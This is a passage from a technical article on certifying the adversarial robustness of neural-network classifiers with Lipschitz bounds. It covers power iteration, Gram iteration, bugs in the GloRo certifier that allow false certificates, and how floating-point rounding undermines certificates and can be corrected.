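- after A⁴ from 0.25 to 1

For larger updates they compute the full exponential.

By the formulas above, only the cut-off after A² can raise the norm. The eigenvalues of A come in pairs ±iλ, so |λ| is at most 0.05/√2. One update therefore raises the norm by at most a factor of 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁷, and a thousand updates could raise it by up to 0.02% in exact arithmetic. At the end of each epoch, the program computes a singular value decomposition and resets all the singular values to 1.

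This calculation assumes that A is skew-symmetric. The paper's update equation includes a step that ensures this, but the pseudocode omits it. Following the pseudocode literally would give updates that don't preserve orthogonality.

Rounding is probably a larger source of error than the truncated series. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant decimal digits. They report neither measured norms nor upper bounds for the trained matrices. When they removed the resets in one experiment, VRA on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. The 72.3% figure assumes L = 1, which is harder to justify without resets because the matrices could drift further from orthogonality.

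The table gives results without synthetic training images. VRA is at radius 36/255.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 VRA | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential layers, largest | 78.5% | 64.4% | – | – |
| Almost-orthogonal layers, largest | 71.6% | 64.0% | – | – |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

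Much of LipNeXt's advantage comes from its size. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has 256 million parameters and BRONet has 68 million. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reaches a VRA of 71.2%, only 0.6 points above BRONet. On ImageNet, LipNeXt has two billion parameters and BRONet has 86 million. BRONet's ImageNet VRA rises to 40.7% when its training includes synthetic images. At the much larger radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt has a VRA of 22.4% on ImageNet.

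The largest LipNeXt has 32 blocks. Each contributes three matrix norms to the product bound, two of them from R, for a total of 96. If each norm were 0.1% above 1, the certified radius would be about 10% too large.

Gram iteration is a poor way to check these norms, because its bound is loosest when all the singular values are equal. For matrices of width 5,792, as in this network, the bound after nine products would be about 0.85% too high per matrix, and the product of all 96 bounds would be about 2.25 times the true product.

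Subtracting the identity solves this problem. If E = XᵀX − I, then

σ1(X)² ≤ 1 + σ1(E) ≤ 1 + ‖E‖_F,

where ‖E‖_F is the Frobenius norm of E. When X is nearly orthogonal, E is small, and even a loose bound on its norm adds little. If the Frobenius norm is still too loose, Gram iteration on E gives a tighter bound. The network has 64 different matrices, and computing XᵀX for all of them takes about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations, which is well under a minute on a modern graphics processor.

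## What happened when a certifier relied on power iteration

In 2021 Leino and colleagues introduced GloRo Nets (short for "globally robust"), which leave the weights free rather than fixing each layer's norm in advance, as networks with constrained layers do. GloRo Nets use power iteration to estimate the norms, both for the training loss and for the certificates issued after training. In 2025 Tobler and colleagues examined the published code and showed that it could issue thousands of false certificates. The immediate cause was a programming error, but even a correct program could not have guaranteed its certificates, because power iteration approaches the norm from below.

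### An extra class for uncertified inputs

A GloRo Net adds one output, ⊥, to an ordinary classifier. It stands for "not certified", and its score is

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + ε · Kᵢⱼ over all rival classes i,

where j is the predicted class, yᵢ is the score of rival i, and Kᵢⱼ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin between the two classes. If y⊥ is at least as high as the predicted class's score, the network returns ⊥ instead of a class. If it is lower, the margin over every rival exceeds ε · Kᵢⱼ, so the prediction is robust at radius ε.

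Suppose the top two scores are 3.0 and 1.8 and K is 2.83. These values match the earlier example, with a margin of 1.2 and L = 2. At ε = 0.3, y⊥ is 2.65 and the network returns the class, but at ε = 0.5, y⊥ is 3.21 and it returns ⊥. The output switches to ⊥ at the certified radius, ε = 0.424.

For training, each label only needs an extra zero for ⊥. This means ⊥ is never the right answer, so an ordinary classification loss penalises the network for both wrong and uncertified predictions. The gradient passes through both the scores and the norms, so an update can reduce the loss by widening the margin or by lowering the norms.

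If the network computes y⊥ with ε/2 instead of ε, two inputs within ε of each other cannot receive different classes, although either may receive ⊥. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both inputs, so if their classes differed, it would have to belong to both.

The norms depend only on the weights, so they can be calculated once and used for every input. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and gives a certificate that holds with high probability, took more than ten hours.

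### Running to convergence

Leino and colleagues accept low estimates during training, provided that someone computes a true upper bound afterwards. For evaluation, they write that the power method "must be run to convergence", and all their VRA figures use norms computed this way, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. But a converged estimate still approaches the norm from below, so this step does not give the upper bound they require.

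They do not specify whether the tolerance applies to the estimate or to the vector, which can affect when the iteration stops. In the earlier run on the example matrix, a test on the estimate would stop the iteration after the first step, with the estimate still 1% too low. The vector changes by 2 × 10⁻⁴ in that step, so a test on the vector would let the iteration continue.

The stored vectors probably prevented errors this large in the published results. Training the CIFAR-10 network included several hundred thousand power steps, which is ample for the vectors to line up with the top singular directions.

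### Later networks that estimate their norms

In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe power iteration as the usual choice for networks that don't constrain their layers. They report that GloRo and box constrained propagation (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) typically run 1 to 10 power iteration steps per training update.

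The certifier computes a separate bound for each input. It uses interval bounds to find activations that cannot change within distance ε of the input, then deletes the corresponding rows and columns from the weight matrices. Deleting rows and columns never raises a spectral norm, so the product of the reduced matrices' norms is at most the global product. But the certifier estimates these norms by power iteration, and in evaluation it stops once the vector changes by at most 10⁻³ in a step. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network this took 137 steps on average. On the example matrix, the first change is only 2 × 10⁻⁴, so it would stop after one step with an estimate 1% too low.

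These estimates also determine whether the closest cases are certified. For one CIFAR-10 network, the global bound already certified 51.0% of the test images, and another 35.2% were misclassified or successfully attacked. Only the remaining 13.8% needed the local bound, which raised the VRA to 54.3%. About 330 of the 10,000 images were therefore certified only because of norms that the program estimated separately for each image. Huang and colleagues warn that a local Lipschitz constant found by gradient ascent is not a sound bound, and the same objection applies to power iteration.

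In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), Hu, Zou and colleagues extended GloRo to much deeper networks. A conventional residual block adds the output of a small network g to its input, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of g. This bound is usually loose, because it is exact only if the input and the output of g point the same way. Their LiResNet replaces g with a single convolution, so the whole block is linear and equivalent to one convolution with a modified kernel. They estimate the norm of that convolution with the power method. They report a VRA of 70.1% on CIFAR-10 and 35.0% on ImageNet, both at radius 36/255.

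*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) kept the GloRo approach for the convolutions but made the dense layers orthogonal. For an invertible matrix V, Cholesky factorisation gives a triangular matrix T with TTᵀ = VVᵀ. The layer uses W = T⁻¹V, and since WWᵀ = T⁻¹VVᵀT⁻ᵀ = I, its norm is 1 apart from rounding. With eight more such layers and additional synthetic training images, the network, CHORD LiResNet, reached a VRA of 78.1% on CIFAR-10.

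Both papers present deterministic guarantees as an advantage over randomised smoothing, which typically allows about 0.1% of certificates to be false. The comparison is fair only if the norms used in the certificates are upper bounds. Otherwise the certifier is still deterministic once the norms are fixed, but its answer may be wrong, and nobody has calculated how likely this is.

### Three bugs in the published code

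Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the GloRo code certify inputs that are not robust.

After each power step, the program normalises the vector by dividing it by its length plus 10⁻⁹. The added constant prevents division by zero. It is harmless for ordinary weights but not for very small ones.

The simplest case is a layer with a single weight w = 10⁻⁵, which is also its norm. The first pass multiplies a vector of length 1 by w², giving length 10⁻¹⁰. The program then divides by 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹, so the new vector has length 0.09 instead of 1. Each later pass shrinks it by a further factor of ten. The final estimate is 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, which is 5.7% below the true norm.

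In the example by Tobler and colleagues, this layer feeds a second one with weights 1 and −1, so an input x gets the scores wx and −wx. The predicted class changes at x = 0. At x = 1 the margin is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the true margin constant is also 2 × 10⁻⁵, which gives the correct radius of 1. The program computes a constant of 1.887 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the radius 1.06. The input −0.05 is within that distance of x = 1 but belongs to the other class.

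An attacker can shrink the weights of one layer in any ReLU network, without changing what the network computes, by repeatedly halving them and doubling the weights of the next layer. This also leaves the product of the true norms the same. Seventeen halvings reduce a layer's norm from 4 to 3 × 10⁻⁵, whose square is about as large as the added constant. Further halvings make the estimate collapse.

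Tobler and colleagues did this to the last two layers of a conventionally trained network that classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with 98.45% accuracy. At ε = 1.58, the GloRo code gave a VRA of 98.42%. Leino and colleagues had reported 62.8% for a network trained to be robust at this radius, and 0.0% for a conventionally trained one. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the test images that the code had certified. The test set has 10,000 images, so at least 86.8% of the certificates were false.

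**Equal scores.** When the program computes y⊥, it should leave out only the predicted class, but it leaves out every class whose score equals the highest score. If all the scores are equal, no competing class remains, so y⊥ becomes minus infinity and the program certifies the input at every radius, even though the input lies on a decision boundary. If only the top two scores are equal, the program computes y⊥ without the closest competing class.

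Exact ties are rare in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows the weights can search for an input whose scores are all zero. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Better norm estimates would not have prevented this bug, because it is unrelated to the norms.

The program failed when a network's weights were too small for its number format. For weights of about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating point stores at full precision, it computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and therefore certified every output at every radius. The true margin constant was 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸. Tobler and colleagues' certifier gives 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is far too high but safe.

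### What a correct program would still get wrong

Tobler and colleagues reported the normalisation and equal-output bugs to the developers. Both are easy to fix. For example, a program can test whether a vector's length is zero instead of adding a constant to the length.

Power iteration inherently estimates the norm from below, and no such fix removes this flaw. Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against a formal statement of what it should do. In their certifier, the calculated norm must never be less than the spectral norm. Power iteration cannot meet that requirement, so they used Gram iteration.

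The stored vectors make this flaw easier to exploit. Leino and colleagues save each layer's power-iteration vector in the same file as the weights and suggest reusing it at test time, so whoever publishes a network also supplies the starting vectors. If a layer has singular values 100 and 1, and the stored vector lies along the singular direction for 1, the program returns a norm of 1, just as the start (0, 1) gave 0.99 on the example matrix. Rounding might eventually introduce a component along the direction for 100, but the stopping test would end the run first. An attacker could do this to every layer of an ordinary network without changing the weights. Drawing a fresh random vector blocks this attack, but the result is still an estimate.

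### Whether the slack hides the error

The slack in the product bound may make up for a slight underestimate of the norms. The evidence mostly supports this defence for networks that nobody has tampered with.

The certifier compares each margin with K · ε, so underestimating K by 2% has the same effect on the reported VRA as reducing the radius ε by 2%. The VRA reported at ε = 0.141 is then the VRA that the correct K would give at ε = 0.138.

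For CHORD LiResNet, the reported VRA falls from 78.1% at radius 36/255 to 66.6% at 72/255, about 0.32 points for each 1/255 increase in radius. The network has 13 convolutions with estimated norms. If each estimate were 0.1% too low, the correct VRA at 36/255 would be about 0.15 points lower than reported, and if each were 1% too low, it would be a little over one point lower.

Tobler and colleagues trained three dense networks with the GloRo method, then compared the GloRo code's results with those from their own certifier on 10,000 test images for each network.

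| Network | Radius | VRA, GloRo code | VRA, guaranteed bound | Certificates lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.41% | 95.40% | 2 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.57% | 79.54% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.17% | 35.95% | 30 |

The certificates counted in the last column are not necessarily false, because an input can lose its certificate and still be robust, and the guaranteed bound is itself somewhat too high. With 12 Gram products, the CIFAR-10 network's product bound can be up to 0.5% too high. The certifier certified 46.12% of the images at radius 0.141. If this share falls roughly linearly from 100% at radius zero, a bound that is 0.5% too high would remove about 27 certificates, which is nearly the whole difference. The power-iteration estimates for this network may therefore have been almost exact.

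The global bound is also very loose near typical images. Leino and colleagues searched for their CIFAR-10 network's steepest slope around individual test images and found an average of 3.7, compared with a global bound of 15.8. Even a bound several times too low might therefore produce few false certificates on ordinary images. However, a search can miss steeper slopes, and an average does not rule out individual images where the bound is much tighter.

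The defence fails when someone chooses the weights adversarially. The network with the single small weight has no slack, so a 5.7% error produces a false certificate. In the altered MNIST network, the product bound was as loose as in conventionally trained networks, but the underestimate exceeded the slack.

Murray tested the same defence against a different kind of error, rounding. The norms were guaranteed upper bounds, but the networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic, while the certificates assumed exact arithmetic. Murray searched ordinary test images for false certificates on the three networks in the table, at the radii shown, and found none. Murray then changed the networks' biases to magnify the rounding errors. This lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but the same search then found 24 false certificates for MNIST, 204 for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. The certifier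 could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it measures neither the slack nor the rounding error.

### Training with the estimate and certifying with a bound

Tobler and colleagues conclude that the GloRo code is good enough for training, but that a verified certifier should issue the certificates when safety or security depends on them. In their own experiments, they discarded the ⊥ output after training, computed the constants Kᵢⱼ from guaranteed bounds and stored them in a table. To certify an input, their program needs only this table, the radius and the network's scores. It does not certify ties, because a margin of zero cannot exceed K · ε.

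Each check takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. The norms take longer, but the program computes them only once per network. Computing them with exact fractions took 17 minutes for MNIST, 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. Murray's version does most of the arithmetic in 64-bit floating point and tracks the rounding errors. It took 5.5, 10.3 and 19.5 seconds respectively on a laptop, and the VRA in real arithmetic was the same to two decimal places.

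The training estimate still has to be fairly accurate, or few inputs will pass the final check. Huang and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with different numbers of power iteration steps per update. They started the iteration from either a new random vector or a saved one.

| Starting vector | Steps | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 0.5% |
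| Random | 5 | 73.7% | 66.8% | 46.0% |
| Random | 10 | 72.0% | 65.8% | 51.6% |
| Saved | 2 | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |

With two steps from a random vector, the estimates were probably so low that the loss did little to keep the norms small. The network was the most accurate of the four, even under attack, but it was almost impossible to certify. Saving the vector solved the problem without additional steps. Certifying the first network with its two-step training estimates would probably have produced a reported VRA far above 0.5%, but that figure would not have been guaranteed.

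The verified certifier does not yet cover the networks with the highest VRA. It handles only dense ReLU networks without biases, and its VRA of 35.95% on CIFAR-10 is less than half that of CHORD LiResNet. Gram iteration on the Fourier blocks of that network's convolutions could give a guaranteed bound for them, if the grid is large enough to cover the zero padding. If the published estimates are as accurate as those in the dense networks, the reported VRA would hardly change.

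## Rounding errors in the bound and in the network

In real arithmetic, Gram iteration never gives a result below the spectral norm, but computers round after almost every operation. Rounding in the certifier can push a computed norm below the true norm, or a computed radius above the true radius. A more careful certifier fixes these errors, but it doesn't fix the rounding in the network it certifies.

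### How a valid formula gives an underestimate

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits: 11 in the 16-bit format (float16), 24 in float32 and 53 in float64. Rounding a result to the nearest available number changes it by at most a fraction u of its size, where u is 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) for float16, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for float32 and about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ for float64. For results very close to zero, rounding also adds a tiny absolute error.

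These errors accumulate in long sums. When a program computes the dot product of two vectors with n entries, the error is at most

γₙ · Σ |aᵢbᵢ|, with γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1,

apart from the tiny absolute errors. As long as nu is small, γₙ is about nu. The bound holds for any order of addition, and it doesn't shrink when positive and negative terms cancel.

A neuron that reads a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 weights. If the first weight is 1 and all the others are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.0001, the spectral norm of this single row is its length, 1.0011. A float32 program that adds up the squares in order starts with 1 and then repeatedly adds 2⁻²⁶. The total rounds back to 1 each time, so the program returns a norm of 1. The Frobenius norm is an upper bound in real arithmetic, but here its computed value is 0.1% below the spectral norm. Adding the small squares first would have given almost exactly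 the right answer.

### Gram iteration in exact fractions

Tobler and colleagues avoid rounding in the certifier by computing with fractions whose numerators and denominators can have any number of digits. But every Gram product roughly doubles the number of digits in the entries, so after 12 products the entries would have about 4,000 times as many.

After each product, their program therefore divides the matrix by a number c, an upper bound on its Frobenius norm, and cuts off every entry after 16 decimal places. Let M be the matrix before the product, B the rescaled Gram matrix, A the truncated version of B, and E = B − A the part cut off. The program knows E exactly. By the triangle inequality, σ1(B) is at most σ1(A) + ‖E‖_F, and since σ1(M)² = c · σ1(B),

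σ1(M) ≤ √(c · (σ1(A) + ‖E‖_F)).

The program saves c and a bound on ‖E‖_F at every step. After the last product, it takes the Frobenius norm of the final matrix and works backwards, applying this formula once per product.

Suppose the program kept only two decimal places and computed six products for the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.99. In exact arithmetic it would return 1.0019. With rounding but without the error terms it would return 0.994, which is below the true norm of 1. With the error terms it would return 1.007.

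Square roots need similar care because most are not fractions. The program uses Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. The new guess exceeds √x by (r − √x)²/(2r), which is never negative, so the program can stop after any step and still have an upper bound.

The iteration stops when a step changes the guess by at most 10⁻¹¹. This explains the very loose bound of 7.3 × 10⁻¹² that the certifier gave for the network with weights near 10⁻³⁸. The guess starts at 1, roughly halves at each step, and stops at 2⁻³⁷, or 7.3 × 10⁻¹².

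### Gram iteration in float64

Murray keeps this structure but computes the Gram products in float64, which takes far less time than multiplying long fractions. Float64 can represent every float32 weight exactly, so the starting matrix contains no error. Each step then works as follows:

1. Compute AᵀA in float64 and call the result N. Calculate a bound ξ on the Frobenius norm of N − AᵀA.
2. Calculate c, an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of N.
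3. Divide N by c in exact fractions and round the entries back to float64. Calculate a bound t on the Frobenius norm of the change that this rounding causes.
4. Save c and the total error δ = t + ξ/c. The product error is divided by c because it arose before the rescaling.

After the last step, the program calculates an upper bound s on the Frobenius norm of the final matrix. It then works backwards through the steps, replacing s with √(c(s + δ)) at each one and rounding the square root up.

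The bound ξ comes from the dot-product formula. Each entry of AᵀA is the dot product of two columns of A, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its error is at most γₚ times the product of the columns' lengths, where p is the number of rows. Combining all the entries gives

‖N − AᵀA‖_F ≤ γₚ · ‖A‖_F²,

again apart from a tiny absolute term. With 512 rows, γₚ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The program computes the Frobenius norms in these formulas in float64. To account for rounding error in each sum of squares, it divides the sum by 1 minus a slightly enlarged γ before taking the square root. In the float32 example above, this correction raises the result from 1 to 1.0046, which is above the true norm of 1.0011.

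On the three image networks, these bounds agree with those of Tobler and colleagues to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for every layer. The time for the CIFAR-10 network falls from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds, a roughly 3,500-fold speed-up. Only part of this comes from float64, because Murray also uses a smaller Gram matrix for the input layer, which would have sped up the exact method too. The two timings also come from different laptops.

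Rump's Cholesky check instead sets the processor to round some results down or up. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) recommends calculated error bounds like Murray's where a program can't safely rely on this directed rounding. It adds that these bounds hold for any matrix-product routine except fast methods such as Strassen's, which do more than add up the ordinary products. A developer who passes the Gram product to an optimised library therefore needs to know which algorithm and precision the library uses. *symveig* (2026) uses the same kind of error formula to make eigenvalue bounds rigorous in float64.

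### Certified radii that round up

Even when the norms are correct, rounding in the final division can make the certified radius slightly too large. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) shows that an attacker can exploit this error. The simplest target is a linear classifier, which predicts one of two classes from the sign of w·x + b. Its certified radius is the exact distance from x to the decision boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, which leaves no margin for rounding error.

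The attack moves x towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values of the perturbation. It succeeds if one of them changes the class without exceeding the radius. For one handwritten digit, the radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful perturbation had a computed length of 333.6087764918924.

The perturbation's length is also rounded, so Jin and colleagues measured it in two ways. With ordinary floating-point lengths, the attack succeeded on about half of their random linear classifiers in higher dimensions, as expected if radii round up as often as down. When they required a guaranteed upper bound on the length to be within the radius, the success rate was about 5%. On classifiers trained to separate pairs of handwritten digits, the highest success rates were 23.24% with floating-point lengths and 0.16% with the guaranteed bound.

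Subtracting a fixed constant from every radius doesn't solve the problem, because rounding errors grow with the numbers involved. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000, although the relative error was tiny because the radii were above 10¹⁶.

They fix this with interval arithmetic. The program replaces each number by a lower and an upper limit, rounds the lower limits down and the upper limits up, and reports the lower limit of the radius. The attack then failed on all the random classifiers. Tobler and colleagues avoid the division by comparing the margin with L · ε in exact fractions.

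These methods make the radius correct for the classifier in real arithmetic. The deployed classifier also rounds when it computes its scores.

### Why a larger Lipschitz constant does not help

The function f(x) = (x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000 returns x in real arithmetic and has Lipschitz constant 1. In float32, the numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the first addition rounds to a multiple of 0.0625. For x = 0.03125 the result is 0, but for the next larger float32 number it is 0.0625. The inputs differ by about 4 × 10⁻⁹, and the outputs differ by nearly 17 million times as much.

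A network behaves similarly on a smaller scale. Rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the ratio in the definition of the Lipschitz constant has no useful upper bound. A largest ratio does exist, because there are only finitely many float32 inputs, but a certificate based on a ratio like the one above would have a radius comparable to the gap between neighbouring inputs.

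Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, observed these jumps in an image classifier. They changed a single pixel by up to one millionth and found that the output fluctuated irregularly. Every ReLU's input stayed on the same side of zero, so in real arithmetic the output would have changed linearly.

They used the jumps to find false certificates from MIPVerify, a verifier that tries to decide exactly whether a prediction is robust. They dimmed test images until the verifier only just certified them as robust, then searched for nearby images that the network classified differently. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, each a combination of an image and one of five ways of computing the convolutions. It succeeded in half of the cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, and in about a fifth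 of the cases that used the other four methods.

### Counterexamples to Lipschitz certificates

A certificate based on the product bound usually leaves a lot of slack, unlike MIPVerify, which leaves almost none. Murray tested whether this slack is large enough to cover the network's rounding errors. The test used the verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues and their three image networks in float32.

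Murray's search started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary, and narrowed down the crossing point to find two very close inputs with different predictions. It found 30 false certificates for each network, at radii from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The radii were larger in float16, between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, and smaller in float64, at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A recheck in exact arithmetic confirmed every pair.

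Such radii are far too small to matter in practice. At the standard radii, Murray's search found no false certificates for the unaltered networks. A certificate would fail at these radii only if the rounding errors exceeded both the amount by which the image passed the check and the slack in the Lipschitz bound.

The attack with altered biases makes the rounding errors large enough. For the handwritten digits, Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and chose output biases that subtract the effect, much as in the function f above. In real arithmetic, the two changes cancel, except that they keep some ReLUs active that would otherwise return zero. In float32, the output layer adds up huge numbers, so its rounding errors are about a million times larger than before, and they remain after the subtraction.

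The Lipschitz constants don't depend on the biases, so the certifier computes the same constants. Accuracy on the digits fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates (0.25%). With biases of three and four million, it found counterexamples to 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

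### Subtracting the rounding error from the margin

Murray's corrected check keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and bounds the rounding error separately. Let m(x) be the margin over a rival class in real arithmetic and m̂(x) the margin that the deployed network produces. Suppose the two differ by at most E₀ at the input x itself, and by at most E₁ at every input within distance ε of x. Then for every such input x′,

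m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁ ≥ m(x) − L·ε − E₁ ≥ m̂(x) − E₀ − L·ε − E₁.

The prediction is therefore robust if

m̂(x) > L·ε + E₀ + E₁

for every rival class. The Lipschitz constant applies only to the middle step, between two real-arithmetic margins. The argument has to pass from floating point to real arithmetic and back, so it subtracts a rounding error twice.

To calculate E₀ and E₁, the certifier follows two numbers through the network: r, a bound on the length of the vector entering a layer, and D, a bound on how far rounding has moved that vector. For a ReLU layer with n inputs, weights W and biases b, the new values are

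r′ = σ1(W) · r + ‖b‖

D′ = (σ1(W) + κ · σ1(|W|)) · D + κ · σ1(|W|) · r + u · ‖b‖,

apart from a tiny absolute term. Here κ is about (n + 1)u, and |W| is the matrix of absolute values. Its norm appears because rounding errors depend on the size of the individual products, even when those products cancel. The calculation starts with D = 0 and r = ‖x‖ for E₀, or r = ‖x‖ + ε for E₁. A similar formula for the last layer converts D and r into an error in the margin.

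Underestimating either norm could make the correction too small, so the program computes upper bounds on both with Gram iteration. It also checks at each layer that no number can overflow, because the error formulas do not hold if one does.

For example, if a layer has 128 inputs, no biases, σ1(W) = 1 and σ1(|W|) = 5, and its input vector has length 10, then κ is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ in float32, so the layer adds at most 0.0004 to D. In float16, κ is about 0.065 and the layer adds up to 3.2.

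With the altered biases, r is at least 1,000,000 · √128, or about 11 million, at the output layer of the digit network. The rounding term alone is about 87 times the combined length of the two output rows, far more than any ordinary margin. The corrected check therefore rejects every counterexample Murray found, but it also certifies no test images for the altered networks, though many of them may well be robust.

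### What the correction costs

The formulas assume the worst case at every layer, so they usually overstate the rounding error. If the certifier can also run the network in float64, it can get a smaller E₀ by replacing some of these assumptions with measurements. At the input x, it measures how far the float32 result entering the last layer is from the float64 result, then adds a bound on the float64 error.

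Measuring the length of each layer's output at x can reduce E₁. Not every input within distance ε can be measured, so the most that a change of size ε could contribute is added to the measured length, along with a bound on the measurement's own error. This usually gives a much smaller r than multiplying norms from the first layer onwards.

Murray ran the check on six networks in float32. The table gives VRA, and its last column uses both kinds of measurement. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and the versions used here have 62 and 47 classes.

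| Network | Real arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | E₀ measured | Both measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.28% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 78.94% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 25.57% | 27.52% |
| Particle physics | 62.69% | 59.13% | 59.98% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 74.97% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 69.74% | 70.06% |

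Without measurements, the CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its VRA. The search for counterexamples on this network's test images found none, so most of the lost certificates were probably valid in float32 as well, but the worst-case bound wasn't enough to prove it.

Murray attributes the loss to the ratio of the input's length to the radius ε. Rounding errors grow with the input's length, whereas the margin that the real-arithmetic check requires grows with ε. The ratio is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers. On average, the correction is 1.09 times L·ε for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times L·ε for EMNIST. The sixfold difference in the ratio explains only part of this fourteenfold difference. The CIFAR-10 network also has about four times as many inputs, which makes κ about four times larger in the first layer.

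Murray also widened the hidden layers of the particle-physics network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, which raised the share of inputs that lost their certificates from 0.42% to 5.93%. Using measurements reduced this share to at most 1.4%.

In float64, every network keeps all its real-arithmetic certificates after the correction, so a developer who can run the network in float64 can avoid the loss. In float16, the check certifies no inputs for any network. For CIFAR-10, the program does not start because nu is 1.5 in the first layer. Bfloat16, in which Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt, has even fewer significant digits. Many accelerators add up 16-bit products in float32, which reduces the error, but Murray's theory doesn't yet model this.

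The check takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, or 5 to 16 with both measurements. The main alternative is ERAN, a verifier that tracks ranges of possible values through the network and can account for rounding. Its float32 mode gave a VRA of 90.46% on MNIST but at most 0.02% on the other four image networks. Murray modified it to do its own calculations in float64 and to allow for the float32 rounding of the network's multiplications, but not of its additions. This version did slightly better than Murray's check on MNIST, at 96.73%, but reached only 3.00% on CIFAR-10. The comparison favors the modified ERAN, because it left out part of the rounding error and certified a smaller set of perturbations.

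### What the computer has checked

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The checked results include the float64 Gram iteration, the overflow conditions, the bounds on D and the certification checks with and without measurements. The proofs assume ten standard facts about the spectral norm, such as σ1(MᵀM) = σ1(M)² and the Frobenius bound.

No such proof covers the roughly 2,000-line Python program that produced the results above. Murray checked that its real-arithmetic part reproduces the verified certifier's output on the three image networks, and audited the floating-point parts by hand. Murray developed both the proofs and the program with generative AI. Rocq would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but a mistake in the Python code could go unnoticed.

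The certifier by Tobler and colleagues has the opposite gap. They verified the program itself in Dafny, relying on a few standard facts about norms, but their specification describes a network that computes in real arithmetic. Nobody has yet combined a verified program with a specification that includes the network's rounding errors.

Murray's theorem also assumes that every operation in the deployed network rounds to the nearest floating-point number and that the activation function adds no rounding error, which is true of ReLU but not of tanh or the sigmoid. TensorFlow breaks the rounding assumption by replacing extremely small float32 results with zero, so Murray ran the networks in NumPy. An extension of the theory covers TensorFlow's behaviour and loses almost no certificates, but it has not been checked in Rocq.

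An attacker can also exploit differences between the arithmetic a verifier assumes and the arithmetic the deployed network uses. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of verifiers state which implementations of a network their results cover.
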